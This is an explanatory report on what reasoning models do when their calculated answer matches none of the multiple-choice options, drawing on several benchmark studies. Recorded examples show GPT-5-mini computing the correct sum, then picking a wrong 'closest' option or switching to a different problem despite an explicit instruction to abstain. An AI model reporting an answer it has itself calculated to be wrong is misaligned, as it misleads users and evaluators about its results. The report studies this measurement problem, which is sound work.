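# When a reasoning model's calculated answer matches no multiple-choice option

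## What happens when a model's calculated answer is not among the options?

Researchers often test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with multiple-choice questions. They give several models the same set of questions (a benchmark) and compare the scores. Each question comes with lettered options and a label, the dataset's record of the correct option. Kim and Jung (2026) point out in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* that the format is popular because it fixes the possible answers in advance and makes automatic scoring easy. It also rests on the assumption that one of the listed options is right.

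A model sometimes calculates an answer that is not among the options. It may then choose an option anyway, often the one closest to its result. The score reflects only whether the chosen letter is right or wrong, so a reader can't tell from it that the calculated answer matched no option.

Most current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Models trained to write long chains of thought are called reasoning models. A typical prompt, from *Intention Collapse* (2026), begins "Think step by step, then choose the correct option" and requires a single letter at the end. In this report, the computed value is the result the model reaches in its chain of thought before it selects an option. The final selection is the letter the model reports and the grader scores, or the model's refusal to pick one.

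The grader is usually a short program that looks for the letter and ignores the rest. *Intention Collapse* counts output as wrong unless it ends with exactly one valid letter. The program in *ABCD* (2026) searches for the words "answer is" followed by a letter and keeps the last occurrence. When such searches fail, some evaluators use a second language model as a judge. The judge in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) receives only the last 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the output. The judge in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) receives the full output and is instructed to extract the conclusion and "not an intermediate value". These methods are sensible when the working leads to the letter, but when it doesn't, the grader discards the value the model calculated.

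A model can also be scored without doing any working. For models whose internal probabilities are accessible, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) ranks three options by the probability the model assigns to the text of each, adjusted for length, and takes the highest as the answer. This method always selects an option and produces no computed value, so it cannot reveal when a model's calculated answer is missing from the options.

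### The series whose sum went missing

Kim and Jung give an unusually clean example. They took mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question, deleted the correct option and let the models either choose from what remained or answer ABSTAIN. One question asks for the sum of

1/eⁿ + 1/(n(n + 1)), with n running from 1 to infinity.

The sum splits into two series. The terms 1/eⁿ form a geometric series with ratio 1/e, which adds up to 1/(e − 1), or about 0.58198. The other terms equal 1/n − 1/(n + 1), so each one cancels part of the next, and they add up to 1. The total is 1 + 1/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58198.

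The original options were 1.234, 1.414, 2.000, 1.581, 2.718, 1.618, 1.789, 1.000, 3.141 and 2.345. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, calculated 1.58198 and selected 1.581, the labelled answer. Kim and Jung then removed 1.581 and repeated the question. The model calculated 1.58198 again, wrote "The closest choice among the options is 1.618" and selected 1.618, even though the prompt included an instruction to answer ABSTAIN if none of the choices was correct and a scoring rule that deducted a point for a wrong answer but nothing for an abstention.

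In the second version, the computed value equals none of the listed options, which is a mismatch. Every listed option is wrong, so this is a no-valid-option question. Selecting an option on such a question when abstention was allowed is an invalid forced choice. GPT-5-mini made one even though its written calculation was correct.

The computed value, 1.58198, is about 0.001 from 1.581 and about 0.036 from 1.618, some 37 times as far. Rounded to three decimals it is 1.582, so whoever wrote 1.581 seems to have cut off the remaining digits instead of rounding. (The same list has 3.141, which looks like π cut off in the same way.) A model that accepted only exact matches would therefore have rejected the labelled answer to a sound question. The first version requires some approximate matching, but in the second, approximate matching without a limit leads to 1.618, which is the golden ratio to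 three decimals and has nothing to do with this series.

### When the nearest option is the right one

Nearest-option selection means choosing the option closest to the computed value even though the two differ. Some human exams make this an official rule. The directions for the calculator part of College Board's *AP Precalculus Practice Exam* (2023) tell students that the exact value does not always appear among the choices, and that when it doesn't, they should select the number that best approximates it.

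In a worked question from *Preparing for the Quantitative Reasoning Measure*, ETS's guide to the GRE admission test for graduate schools, test-takers must find the approximate cost of petrol for a 350-mile drive at 33 miles per gallon and $2.95 per gallon. The calculation gives about $31.29, and the correct option is $30, from a list of $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50. But the guide's general advice for single-answer questions is that a test-taker whose result is not listed has probably made a mistake and needs to rethink the approach. This is good advice on the GRE because ETS guarantees that the correct answer is one of the choices. Kim and Jung delete the correct choice, so that guarantee no longer holds.

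AI researchers also write nearest-option rules into their prompts. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), the instructions for a mathematics task include "If none of the options are precisely correct, choose the closest one." A model that selected 1.618 under that prompt would be following instructions, so it would be unfair to count the selection as a failure.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) shows the same habit on a question that has no word like "approximately" in it, about an electron moving at half the speed of light. A sample of supposedly correct reasoning gives a kinetic energy of 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, which is not an option, and selects 1.37 × 10⁻¹⁴ with the remark "Closest is A". A deliberately spoiled version, shown beside it, gives 3.39 × 10⁻¹⁴ and selects 3.21 × 10⁻¹⁴. The spoiled result is proportionally nearer to its option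 (about 5 per cent off) than the unspoiled one (about 8 per cent), so closeness to an option is poor evidence that the working is right.

A fixed percentage can't determine whether an option is close enough to the calculated answer. The correct $30 differs from the calculated petrol cost by about 4 per cent, while the incorrect 1.618 differs from the sum of the series by only 2.3 per cent. The two questions require different levels of precision, and the options are a good guide to how much is needed. ETS advises test-takers to look at the options because choices in round tens need only a rough estimate, while finely spaced ones need more care. The series question has options printed to three decimals, so a matching value should agree to about the third decimal.

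Tolerances that work well for open questions can fail badly here. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, had models calculate answers without seeing any options, and accepted an answer *a* to a question with reference value *r* if

|*a* − *r*| / |*r*| ≤ 0.05,

that is, if it lay within 5 per cent. They also regraded the answers to 670 atmospheric-science questions at 10 and 20 per cent. Going from 5 to 20 per cent raised accuracy by no more than 3.4 percentage points, so near misses explained little of what the models got wrong. For that purpose the 5 per cent rule looks harmless. Applied to the series, however, it accepts everything from about 1.503 to 1.661, a range that takes in both 1.581 and 1.618. A tolerance for comparing a computed value with a list has to be smaller than half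 the distance between neighbouring options, or a single value can match two of them.

One workable rule for the series would allow a difference of up to one unit in the last printed digit, or 0.001. That rule barely admits 1.581 and excludes 1.618 by a wide margin. A stricter rule, under which the option must be the correctly rounded value, also excludes 1.581 and would produce a mismatch even in the original question. Either rule is defensible, but the evaluator has to choose one before seeing the result, because anyone who can widen the tolerance afterwards can make any computed value fit. The model also has to apply a fixed tolerance, because a search for the closest option always finds one, barring ties, even when no option is within 0.001. GPT-5-mini's written output includes a search for the closest option but no check against a tolerance.

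Units and notation need to be settled before the numbers are compared. In a question Kim and Jung found about the ratio of toucans to parrots in a zoo, the labelled answer was 1:04, meaning 1:4, and another option was 15:60, which is the same ratio. A model that calculated 15:60 could select either option without a mismatch.

### Six responses, and what the reader learns from them

A model can respond to a real mismatch in several ways. The examples below use the series question without 1.581, except the one about graphs. The nearest-option and changed-problem examples come from GPT-5-mini's recorded outputs in Kim and Jung's paper, and the others are invented.

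- Flag it: "The sum is about 1.582, which is not among the options."
- Abstain: the output ends with ABSTAIN in place of a letter.
- Recheck the work: the model adds up both series again before selecting anything.
- Take the nearest option: 1.58198 leads to 1.618.
- Change the problem: the correct answer to a question about graphs, 3, is missing, so the model answers a related question whose answer, 6, is listed.
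- Return to an earlier answer: the output opens with a guess of 2.000, derives 1.58198 and closes with 2.000.

A model can combine several of these. Rechecking is a sensible first step, since a mistake in the working can produce a mismatch even when the correct answer is on the list. Ran and colleagues found that when a model's calculated answer was far off, the model often reached the same wrong value in the multiple-choice version and then selected the nearest option. Rechecking might have helped there. On the series question, it would only have confirmed 1.58198, and the model would still have had to decide what to report.

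Unlike the other responses, flagging concerns what the reader is told, and it is compatible with any final selection. This matters for judging the behaviour fairly, because when a test demands a letter and allows no abstention, guessing is reasonable and misleads nobody as long as the model identifies the answer as a guess. Ran and colleagues report that in the clearest of their cases, the model stated outright that the computed value was not among the options, then selected the nearest one anyway.

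GPT-5-mini's response to the series question is less explicit, but it does not hide the mismatch. It shows 1.58198 and calls 1.618 the "closest" choice, so an attentive reader can see the problem, although the quoted passage never says that no option is correct. A response would conceal the mismatch if it calculated 1.58198 and then ended with "≈ 1.618", as if the two were equal, or if it rationalised 1.618 with a reason that the calculation does not support. A prompt can encourage this. The prompt in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* tells the model to choose the closest option when none is exact, and to ensure that its reasoning "clearly supports the selected answer". To meet both demands honestly, the model has to say that the option is only the closest one.

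Readers can check whether an output discloses a mismatch by reading the text, but they can only infer whether the model in some sense detected that its result did not fit. That inference is fairly safe when the output contains the word "closest" next to two different numbers, and much weaker when the output doesn't mention the difference.

A grader that reads only the letter gives the same mark whether or not the response discloses that the answer is a guess. Some evaluations also remove that disclosure. In *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities* (2025), a second model reads the first model's reasoning and assigns it to one of the options. Its instructions forbid it to state that none of them match and require it to choose the closest option for numerical answers. If the first model had derived 1.58198 and written that none of the options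 was correct, this procedure would still have recorded its answer as 1.618.

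## How does this differ from an arithmetic error?

An arithmetic error happens while a model is calculating its answer. GPT-5-mini correctly calculated 1.58198 but then chose 1.618, so its error came after the calculation. A grader that checks only the selected letter marks both kinds of answer wrong. Distinguishing them requires checking the full output to see whether the calculated value is correct and whether the final selection matches it.

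A selection agrees with the computed value when the model picks the option that matches it. If no option matches, the model can still act on its result by abstaining, or by choosing "none of the above" if the test offers it. The table shows how both questions apply to four answers to the series problem.

| | Selection agrees with the computed value | Selection disagrees with the computed value |
|---|---|---|
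| Computed value right | Calculates 1.58198, selects 1.581 | Calculates 1.58198, selects 1.618 because 1.581 is missing |
| Computed value wrong | Leaves out the terms 1/eⁿ, calculates 1, selects 1.000 | Works out 1/(e − 1) as 0.562, calculates 1.562, selects 1.581 |

The top row shows GPT-5-mini's answers from Kim and Jung's experiment, and the bottom row shows hypothetical answers that use the original ten options.

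Arithmetic errors belong in the bottom row. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), which classifies models' mistakes in medical calculations, uses the term only for cases where "Pure math is wrong despite correct formula and inputs". Its definition includes omitted terms as well as wrong sums, so both hypothetical answers qualify. A wrong value that results from choosing the wrong formula or misreading a number does not.

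A calculator would prevent the 0.562 slip, but it wouldn't help the model that chose 1.618, which already had the right value. The grader that checks only the letter gives a point to the model that made the slip, because 1.581 happens to be the option closest to 1.562.

### Right working, wrong answer, nothing missing

A model can give an answer that differs from its calculated result when no option matches, but also when the question has no options. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) took 583 problems that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B had answered wrongly and sorted the errors by hand into 21 classes. The problems came from MATH, a benchmark of school and early university mathematics with free-form answers.

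Yoshida and colleagues found incorrect numerical calculations in 61 of the problems. In 37, about 6.3 per cent, the model had derived the correct conclusion but gave a different value as its final answer, which they call a transcription mistake. In 38, it had derived several candidate answers and picked the wrong one. (A problem can fall into more than one class.) They looked only at wrong answers, so the 6.3 per cent is a share of those, not of all the model's answers. The 37 problems are less than 1 per cent of the full test set of 5,000.

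Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, found a purer case in logic. They gave models the truth table of a logical operator, sometimes under an invented name such as TARN, and asked for the value of an expression that applied the operator several times in a row. When the expression applied it seven times, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered 31 of 450 problems incorrectly, even though every step it wrote in those 31 was correct. When Rao and colleagues showed these chains of reasoning to Claude in new conversations and asked what value the last step had produced, it gave the correct value every time.

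The only options were True and False, so the correct answer was always available. These errors are in the same table cell as GPT-5-mini's 1.618, but they involve no mismatch, so a missing option can't explain them.

### How a wrong value can earn a point

Picking the nearest option can also hide a calculation error. A model may make a mistake, get a value that matches no option and pick the closest one. If that option is the labelled answer, the grader marks it correct.

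The spacing of the options determines how large a mistake a model can make and still choose the correct one. In the original series question, the options on either side of 1.581 are 1.414 and 1.618, so a model that always takes the nearest option will be marked correct for any value between the midpoints, 1.4975 and 1.5995. In the GRE petrol question, where the options are $10 apart, any value between $25 and $35 leads to the correct $30. When the correct option is the largest on the list, there is no upper limit. If $50 had been correct, a model that calculated $5,000 would still have chosen it.

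*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a grading method that would miss all of these cases. The method separates logical errors from non-logical ones, such as arithmetic slips and miscopied numbers, because comparing final answers can't distinguish them. But it first compares the final answers and labels a response correct if they match. It diagnoses only the remaining responses, so it never diagnoses an error that leads to the right option.

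Ran and colleagues measured how much higher models score when they can see the options. On their 670 atmospheric-science questions, each model chose from four options and, separately, wrote a program to calculate the answer without seeing any options. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the right option on 80.1 per cent of the questions but calculated an acceptable value on 49.6 per cent.

Some of that difference comes from lucky guesses, so Ran and colleagues adjusted the multiple-choice accuracy *p* with the formula

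(*p* − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4),

which gives zero to a model that guesses at random among four options. GPT-5.5's 80.1 per cent became 73.5. Even under the loosest tolerance, 20 per cent, its calculated answers reached only 53.0, which left a gap of 20.5 percentage points. For the six models they compared, the gap ranged from 20 to 39 points.

Wrong labels accounted for part of the gap. Ran and colleagues judged the answer keys of 19 of the 67 question templates to be defective. Without those questions, the gap was between 12 and 27 points for the three models they could recheck. Under a defective key, a model loses the point if it calculates the right value and reports it, but gets the point if it drops that value for the labelled option.

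We can't attribute the whole remaining gap to nearest-option selection. Ran and colleagues don't report how often models moved from a wrong value to the closest option, and a model can also eliminate implausible options or work backwards from them. On questions that ask for several quantities, choosing the correct letter earns full credit even if the model's program gets one quantity wrong. Writing a working program also adds difficulty, though probably not much for the stronger models, whose scores with and without code were within about 3 points of each other on Ran and colleagues' own questions.

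### Grading the working and the selection separately

Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, come closer to filling in the table because they graded each model's working and selection separately. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B between late October and early December 2024, so their results are dated. In Kim and Jung's tests, newer models still made the same kind of selection, at rates of 8.6 to 45.5 per cent on questions they had reliably solved.

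Song and colleagues took 300 word problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school mathematics, and 300 deduction problems from bAbI, such as working out where the milk was before it was in the bedroom. They added two irrelevant facts to each bAbI problem. They presented every problem in short-answer, multiple-choice and true-or-false form.

The standard multiple-choice version had five options, and the last was always "Something else". For the mathematics problems, one wrong number differed from the true answer by 5 per cent and another by 20 per cent. A third came from combining numbers in the problem with random operators. When "Something else" was the correct answer, a random number with as many digits as the true answer replaced it.

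One of the paper's examples has the true answer 23 and the options 41.0, 27.6, 24.15, 1350.0 and "Something else". The appendix prints it under a question about eggs, apparently by mistake, since the options and the model's output belong to a problem about cars at a rink. GPT-4o subtracted 12 red, 10 green and 30 blue cars from a total of 75, got 23 yellow ones and chose "Something else". A model that takes the nearest number would choose 24.15, which is exactly 5 per cent too high. Rounding wouldn't justify that choice, because the number of cars must be a whole number.

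A program graded the final selections by matching text. People graded the reasoning and accepted it only if every step was correct. The first author trained three students for this and spot-checked the results. Each grader marked a different set of outputs, so apart from those spot checks, the study has no measure of how consistently they judged.

In one version of the test, "Something else" was the correct answer to all 300 problems. The GSM8K results follow, in per cent.

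| Model | Short-answer accuracy | Reasoning accuracy, "Something else" correct | Final-selection accuracy, "Something else" correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.00 | 92.67 | 97.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.60 | 80.00 | 16.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.33 | 76.67 | 19.00 |
| Gemma 7B | 58.67 | 54.00 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.00 | 42.00 | 5.33 |

Removing the correct number from the options hardly affected GPT-3.5's arithmetic. The model reasoned about as well as it did on the short-answer questions, but it chose the right option on only one problem in six. Llama 3 8B and Gemma show the same pattern, though Gemma's arithmetic is somewhat weaker.

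### A lower bound from two percentages

Song and colleagues report the two accuracies separately and don't say how often correct reasoning and a wrong selection occurred together. A minimum follows from the totals. Let *R* be the share of problems with correct reasoning, *S* the share with a correct selection and *B* the share with both. The share with correct reasoning and a wrong selection is *R* − *B*. Since *B* can't be larger than *S*,

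*R* − *B* ≥ *R* − *S*.

For GPT-3.5, that gives 80.00 − 16.67 = 63.33 per cent. The model reasoned correctly on 240 problems and selected the correct option on 50. Even if all 50 correct selections followed correct reasoning, the model reasoned correctly but selected the wrong option on 190 problems. The true number could be as high as 240, if every correct selection followed faulty reasoning.

The same subtraction gives at least 57.67 per cent for Llama 3 8B, 52.00 for Gemma and 36.67 for Llama 3.2 1B. Gemma is the most extreme case. It reasoned correctly on 162 problems but selected the correct option on 6, so at least 156 correct solutions ended in a wrong selection.

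These minimums are conservative because the reasoning was graded strictly, so a model that reached the right number through one flawed step didn't count as having reasoned correctly. But a "wrong selection" includes outputs where the model selected nothing. The bound shows that the models failed after finishing the arithmetic, but not that they always chose the nearest number.

This failure can look like poor arithmetic if we compare only the model's multiple-choice and short-answer scores. In another version of the test, where "Something else" was correct for only one problem in five, GPT-3.5's selection accuracy was 69.67 per cent, about 10 points below its short-answer accuracy. But its reasoning accuracy was 81.00 per cent, slightly higher than without the options.

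The "Something else" problems are enough to explain the lower score. GPT-3.5 selected the right option 83.67 per cent of the time when "Something else" was never correct, and 16.67 per cent of the time when it was always correct. Weighting these results four to one gives an average of 70.27 per cent, close to the 69.67 per cent that Song and colleagues observed.

### Why GPT-4o's figures run the other way

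GPT-4o is the only model in the table that selected the correct option more often than it reasoned correctly. This is because a model that finds its value isn't on the list and selects "Something else" will be right almost regardless of what it calculated. For example, if GPT-4o had miscounted the yellow cars and got 22, that number wouldn't have been on the list either, and "Something else" would still have been correct.

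GPT-4o selected the correct option more often than it reasoned correctly (293 problems versus 278), so at least 15 of its correct selections followed faulty reasoning. Since its reasoning was faulty on only 22 problems, the multiple-choice format hid at least two thirds of its mistakes. It made only 7 wrong selections and therefore discarded a correct result at most 7 times, compared with at least 190 times for GPT-3.5.

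So the high score is good evidence that GPT-4o could reject a list of wrong numbers, but weaker evidence about its arithmetic. To measure both, an evaluator has to grade the working or ask for the calculated number.

The difference is much larger on the bAbI problems. When "Something else" was always correct, GPT-4o selected the correct option on 83.67 per cent of them but reasoned correctly on only 41.81 per cent. It reasoned correctly on 81.67 per cent when "Something else" was never correct. GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 37.67 per cent and selected the correct option on 10.67 per cent, so it reasoned correctly but chose the wrong option on at least 27 per cent.

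GPT-3.5 also went wrong on these problems, even though the answers are places such as "kitchen" and "garden" and there is no nearest number to choose. But its reasoning was also much worse when the answer was missing from the options, so the clear separation between calculation and selection in the GSM8K results may not apply to other kinds of problem.

### What the wrong selections looked like

Song and colleagues also read the faulty outputs and sorted them into ten patterns. Their percentages are shares of the outputs with a fault in the reasoning, the selection or both, and come from the five-option version in which "Something else" was correct for one problem in five.

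In the pattern called "Proximity helps correctness", the working is nearly right and the model still chooses the correct option. The hypothetical case in which 1.562 led to 1.581 would fit this pattern. It appeared in only about 1 per cent of Gemma's faulty multiple-choice outputs, so it was a minor source of undeserved points.

A model could also select the right option despite faulty reasoning in other ways, including by guessing. When "Something else" was never the correct answer, Gemma selected the right option on 202 GSM8K problems but reasoned correctly on 182, so at least 20 of its correct answers followed faulty reasoning.

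More often, a model reasoned correctly but failed to choose "Something else". It recalculated repeatedly, trying to reach one of the listed numbers, all of which were wrong on these problems. This made up about 29 per cent of Gemma's faulty outputs and 14 per cent of Llama 3 8B's. Unlike a single recheck, this uses the options to decide when the arithmetic is right.

Song and colleagues also observed that when the models' results matched no option, the models often chose the closest number instead of "Something else". They give no count for this, so it's unclear how much of GPT-3.5's 63.33 per cent it explains. Because a model may choose a wrong number after calculating correctly, its choice is a poor guide to what went wrong.

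Some of the trouble may have come from the phrase "Something else", which is unusual on exams. When Song and colleagues replaced it with "None of the above" and made that the correct answer to every GSM8K problem, GPT-3.5's selection accuracy rose from 16.67 to 32.33 per cent, or from 50 problems to 97. They don't report the model's reasoning accuracy for this version. If it stayed near 80 per cent, the model still selected the wrong option after correct reasoning on at least 47 per cent of the problems. With eleven options instead of five, the new wording raised accuracy only from 11.33 to 12.00 per cent.

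## How often do models pick an option after the correct one is removed?

Kim and Jung give the most direct answer for recent models. They tested nine models, including on mathematics questions that each model had reliably answered before. When the correct option was removed from these questions, the models picked a wrong one between 8.6 and 45.5 per cent of the time. The rate was between 9 and 20 per cent for most of the models.

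They started with the 1,237 mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro that have ten options. Deleting the labelled option leaves no valid option only if the label was right and no other option is equivalent to it. To check this, they asked ChatGPT and Gemini to work through the questions in batches of 20 and report any wrong labels or leftover correct answers, then made the final decisions themselves. They excluded 119 questions, almost one in ten, which left 1,118. In 47 of the excluded questions the label looked wrong, and in 72 another option might also have been correct, as in the zoo question that lists both 1:04 and 15:60.

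Each model answered these questions under two conditions. In the original condition, the prompt listed all ten options and the model had to pick one. In the other, the prompt listed only the nine incorrect options and included the instruction and one-point penalty from the series example. The scoring rule also offered 4 points for a correct answer. No model could earn these points, but omitting them would have revealed that the correct option was missing. Kim and Jung ran both conditions three times, with a new conversation for each question.

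After the deletion, GPT-5-mini picked an option on 20.2 per cent of all 1,237 questions, but on only 14.4 per cent of the 1,118 left after the exclusions. These figures imply that it picked an option on about 89 of the 119 excluded questions, and many of those picks may have been right.

Kim and Jung don't estimate how many faulty questions their check missed, which matters most for the models that did best. Gemini-3.0-Flash picked a wrong option on about 93 of the questions it had solved. If the check missed 20 faulty questions, they could account for about a fifth of those failures.

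### Four rates

Kim and Jung report two rates over all the questions. The abstention rate is the share of usable responses that end in ABSTAIN, and the invalid forced-choice rate is the share that end in a letter. A response is usable if the model finished it and it contains a valid letter or ABSTAIN, so the two rates add up to 100 per cent.

They then recalculate both rates using only the questions that the model had answered correctly in all three original runs.

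The second pair of rates is more informative because a model can pick a wrong option for two different reasons. It may guess because it can't sum the series and so can't tell that all nine options are wrong. Or it may find the sum three times and still select 1.618, in which case it has failed to reject the options.

GPT-5-mini made an invalid forced choice on 14.4 per cent of all 1,118 questions, or about 161. On the 1,068 questions it had reliably solved, the rate was 12.8 per cent, or about 137 questions. The other 24 or so invalid choices fell on the 50 questions it hadn't reliably solved, a rate of nearly half. GPT-5-mini was therefore far more likely to pick an option when it didn't know the answer, but about 85 per cent of its invalid choices came on questions it could solve, because it could solve most of them.

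A question counts as "solved" here if the model chose the right letter in all three runs, even if its working was wrong. A model guessing at random among ten options would do this on about one question in a thousand, so the three runs rule out most lucky guesses. But a model could still make the same mistake in every run and choose the right letter because it was the option closest to its wrong answer. Kim and Jung didn't grade the working, so they can't say how often this happened.

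### Results for nine models

The table gives the results in per cent, except for the number of solved questions.

| Model | Accuracy with all ten options | Questions solved in all three runs | Invalid forced choice, all questions | Invalid forced choice, solved questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4 | 847 | 11.0 | 8.6 |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 96.2 | 1,025 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5 | 98.3 | 1,080 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
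| GPT-5-mini | 97.5 | 1,068 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 96.5 | 1,046 | 16.2 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1 | 1,004 | 18.9 | 15.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 1,051 | 20.7 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3 | 1,032 | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1 | 726 | 52.2 | 45.5 |

Accuracy on the original questions poorly predicts how often a model makes invalid choices (last column). GPT-4.1-mini answered slightly more of the original questions correctly than GPT-5-nano did, but it made invalid choices almost twice as often. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite were within 0.2 points of each other in accuracy, but their invalid-choice rates differed by about 6 points.

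The last column isn't a strict ranking, because each model has its own set of solved questions. GPT-4.1-nano's 726 are probably easier on average than GPT-5's 1,080, which would make GPT-4.1-nano's 45.5 per cent look worse, since it failed to reject the options on nearly half of the questions it had got right every time.

Kim and Jung also tested two of the models on 400 questions from several subjects in MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. They excluded 60 questions for the same two reasons. GPT-5-mini solved 309 of the remaining 340 and then made an invalid forced choice on 42.2 per cent of those 309, more than three times its rate in mathematics. Qwen3-8B's rate rose to 32.7 per cent.

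One possible reason is that options outside mathematics are often better or worse rather than simply right or wrong. If the best description of a historical event is removed, the second best may still look acceptable, whereas 1.618 is plainly not the sum of the series. Many non-mathematical questions also require no calculation, so a high rate on them is weak evidence about models that discard a calculated answer.

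### When guessing pays

The scoring rule makes it possible to work out when a model that wants points should pick an option. Let *p* be the probability that the option is correct. Picking it earns 4 points with probability *p* and loses 1 point with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected score is

4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1.

Abstaining earns 0, so picking is better when *p* is above 1/5. For a penalty of *c* points in place of 1, the same calculation gives

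*p* > *c* / (4 + *c*).

Kim and Jung also tried penalties of 0.5 and 2, for which the threshold is 1/9 and 1/3.

If a model believed that one of the nine options was right but had no idea which, each would have a probability of 1/9. That is exactly the threshold under the mildest penalty, so the model would neither gain nor lose on average by guessing. Under the standard penalty of 1, it would lose an average of 4/9 of a point per guess.

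So GPT-5-mini's choice of 1.618 makes sense under the standard rule only if the model gave that option more than a one in five chance of being the labelled answer, and it's hard to see why it would. The graph question is a closer call. It asks for the smallest number of points in a graph that guarantees either three points all joined to one another or two points that aren't joined. GPT-5-mini's output contains the deleted answer, 3, and says it is "not among the choices". It then switches to the better-known version of the problem, which has three unjoined points instead of two and whose answer is 6, and ends with "the intended answer must be 6".

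The prompt told the model what to do if none of the choices was correct, and 6 is not a correct answer to the question as written, although someone who suspected a misprint might well put the chance of one above 20%.

### The size of the penalty made almost no difference

Kim and Jung ran six of the models under all three penalties. On solved questions, no model's invalid forced-choice rate varied by more than 1.5 percentage points. GPT-5-mini's rate was 13.1 per cent with a penalty of 0.5, 12.8 with 1 and 13.2 with 2.

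The result doesn't quite show that the models ignored the penalty, because raising it from 0.5 to 2 should change a choice only if the model gives its option a probability between 1/9 and 1/3. A model sure that the question writer meant 6 would pick 6 at every penalty, and one sure that all nine options were wrong would always abstain. If most cases are like that, even a model that followed the rule perfectly would pick an option about equally often at every penalty.

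Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, avoided this by telling models the probability that a given answer was correct. He then gave them a threshold and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average was 0.037. Moon used 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to GPT-5. He also notes that in an earlier test, four frontier models did abstain more often when the threshold rose.

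In his main experiment, the models answered short factual questions without options. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points, though there was little room for it to rise. Without the line there was plenty of room, but the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points when it should have raised it.

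Moon's thresholds cover a much wider range than Kim and Jung's, which run from 0.11 to 0.33. Together, the two experiments make it fairly likely that the stated stakes don't affect whether a model answers, at least for small models.

### The wording of the instruction made a large difference

Kim and Jung compared three instructions about abstaining, all with a penalty of 1. The first only said that the scoring rule allowed ABSTAIN and asked the model to maximise its expected score. The second told the model to abstain if it was unsure. The third, used in the main experiment, told it to abstain if none of the choices was correct. The table shows invalid forced choices on solved questions, in per cent.

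| Model | Scoring rule only | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if none is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 31.2 | 32.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 21.7 | 22.8 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4 | 20.8 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1 | 48.2 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7 | 65.0 | 45.5 |

Gemini-3.0-Flash gained the most from the explicit instruction. Its invalid choices fell from about 320 of its 1,025 solved questions to about 93.

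Telling the models to abstain if they were unsure did much less, and GPT-4.1-mini's rate went up. A model that has correctly calculated 1.58198 has no reason to be unsure about the sum, so the instruction may not seem to apply.

I would also judge the first column more leniently than the last. When the prompt gives only the scoring rule, it may be reasonable to assume that the list contains a correct answer, since finding it earns 4 points. On that assumption, the nearest option is a sensible pick. The explicit instruction removes the assumption, so the remaining 9.1 per cent is harder to excuse.

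### Answers without written working

Kim and Jung repeated the test with a prompt that asked for only the answer, with no explanation. GPT-5-mini's rate of invalid choices on solved questions hardly changed, going from 12.8 to 13.4 per cent, probably because the model can still do hidden reasoning before it replies.

GPT-4.1-mini, which has no such hidden reasoning, went from picking an option 27.6 per cent of the time to 58.4 per cent. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite went from 13.6 to 69.5 per cent. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on the original questions also halved, from 95.3 to 47.7 per cent. A model that never works out the sum has no value to compare with the options, so it makes sense that these models became worse at rejecting the options as well as at finding the right one.

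### How far to trust the figures

Kim and Jung set GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and the two Gemini models to low reasoning effort, and Claude Sonnet 5 to medium. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5 would do better than 10.2 per cent if it reasoned for longer. The two GPT-4.1 models, which had high rates, are an older, non-reasoning kind of model.

Qwen3-8B had the lowest rate, 8.6 per cent, but this figure is the least reliable because only 77 per cent of the model's responses were usable after the correct option was removed, compared with at least 96 per cent for every other model in the table. It left 21.4 per cent of its responses unfinished, up from 5.6 per cent when the correct option was present. It may have kept rechecking its work until it reached the 8,192-token limit, but Kim and Jung don't say whether it did.

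The rates leave out these unusable responses. Over all 1,118 questions, Qwen3-8B picked an option in about 8.5 per cent of its responses. If it would have picked an option in every unusable response, the figure would be about 31.6 per cent. So its true rate could be anywhere from the best to the second worst in the table.

The GPT-4.1 models' rates also depend on the program that extracts the answer. For their main results, Kim and Jung accepted small variations in how a model writes its final line. When they accepted only the exact format, GPT-4.1-nano's rate on solved questions fell from 45.5 to 34.7 per cent, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 27.6 to 23.9. The rates fell because the stricter program also rejected many correct answers to the original questions, which left a different and smaller set of solved ones, not because the models behaved better. The other four models they checked gave the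 same results either way.

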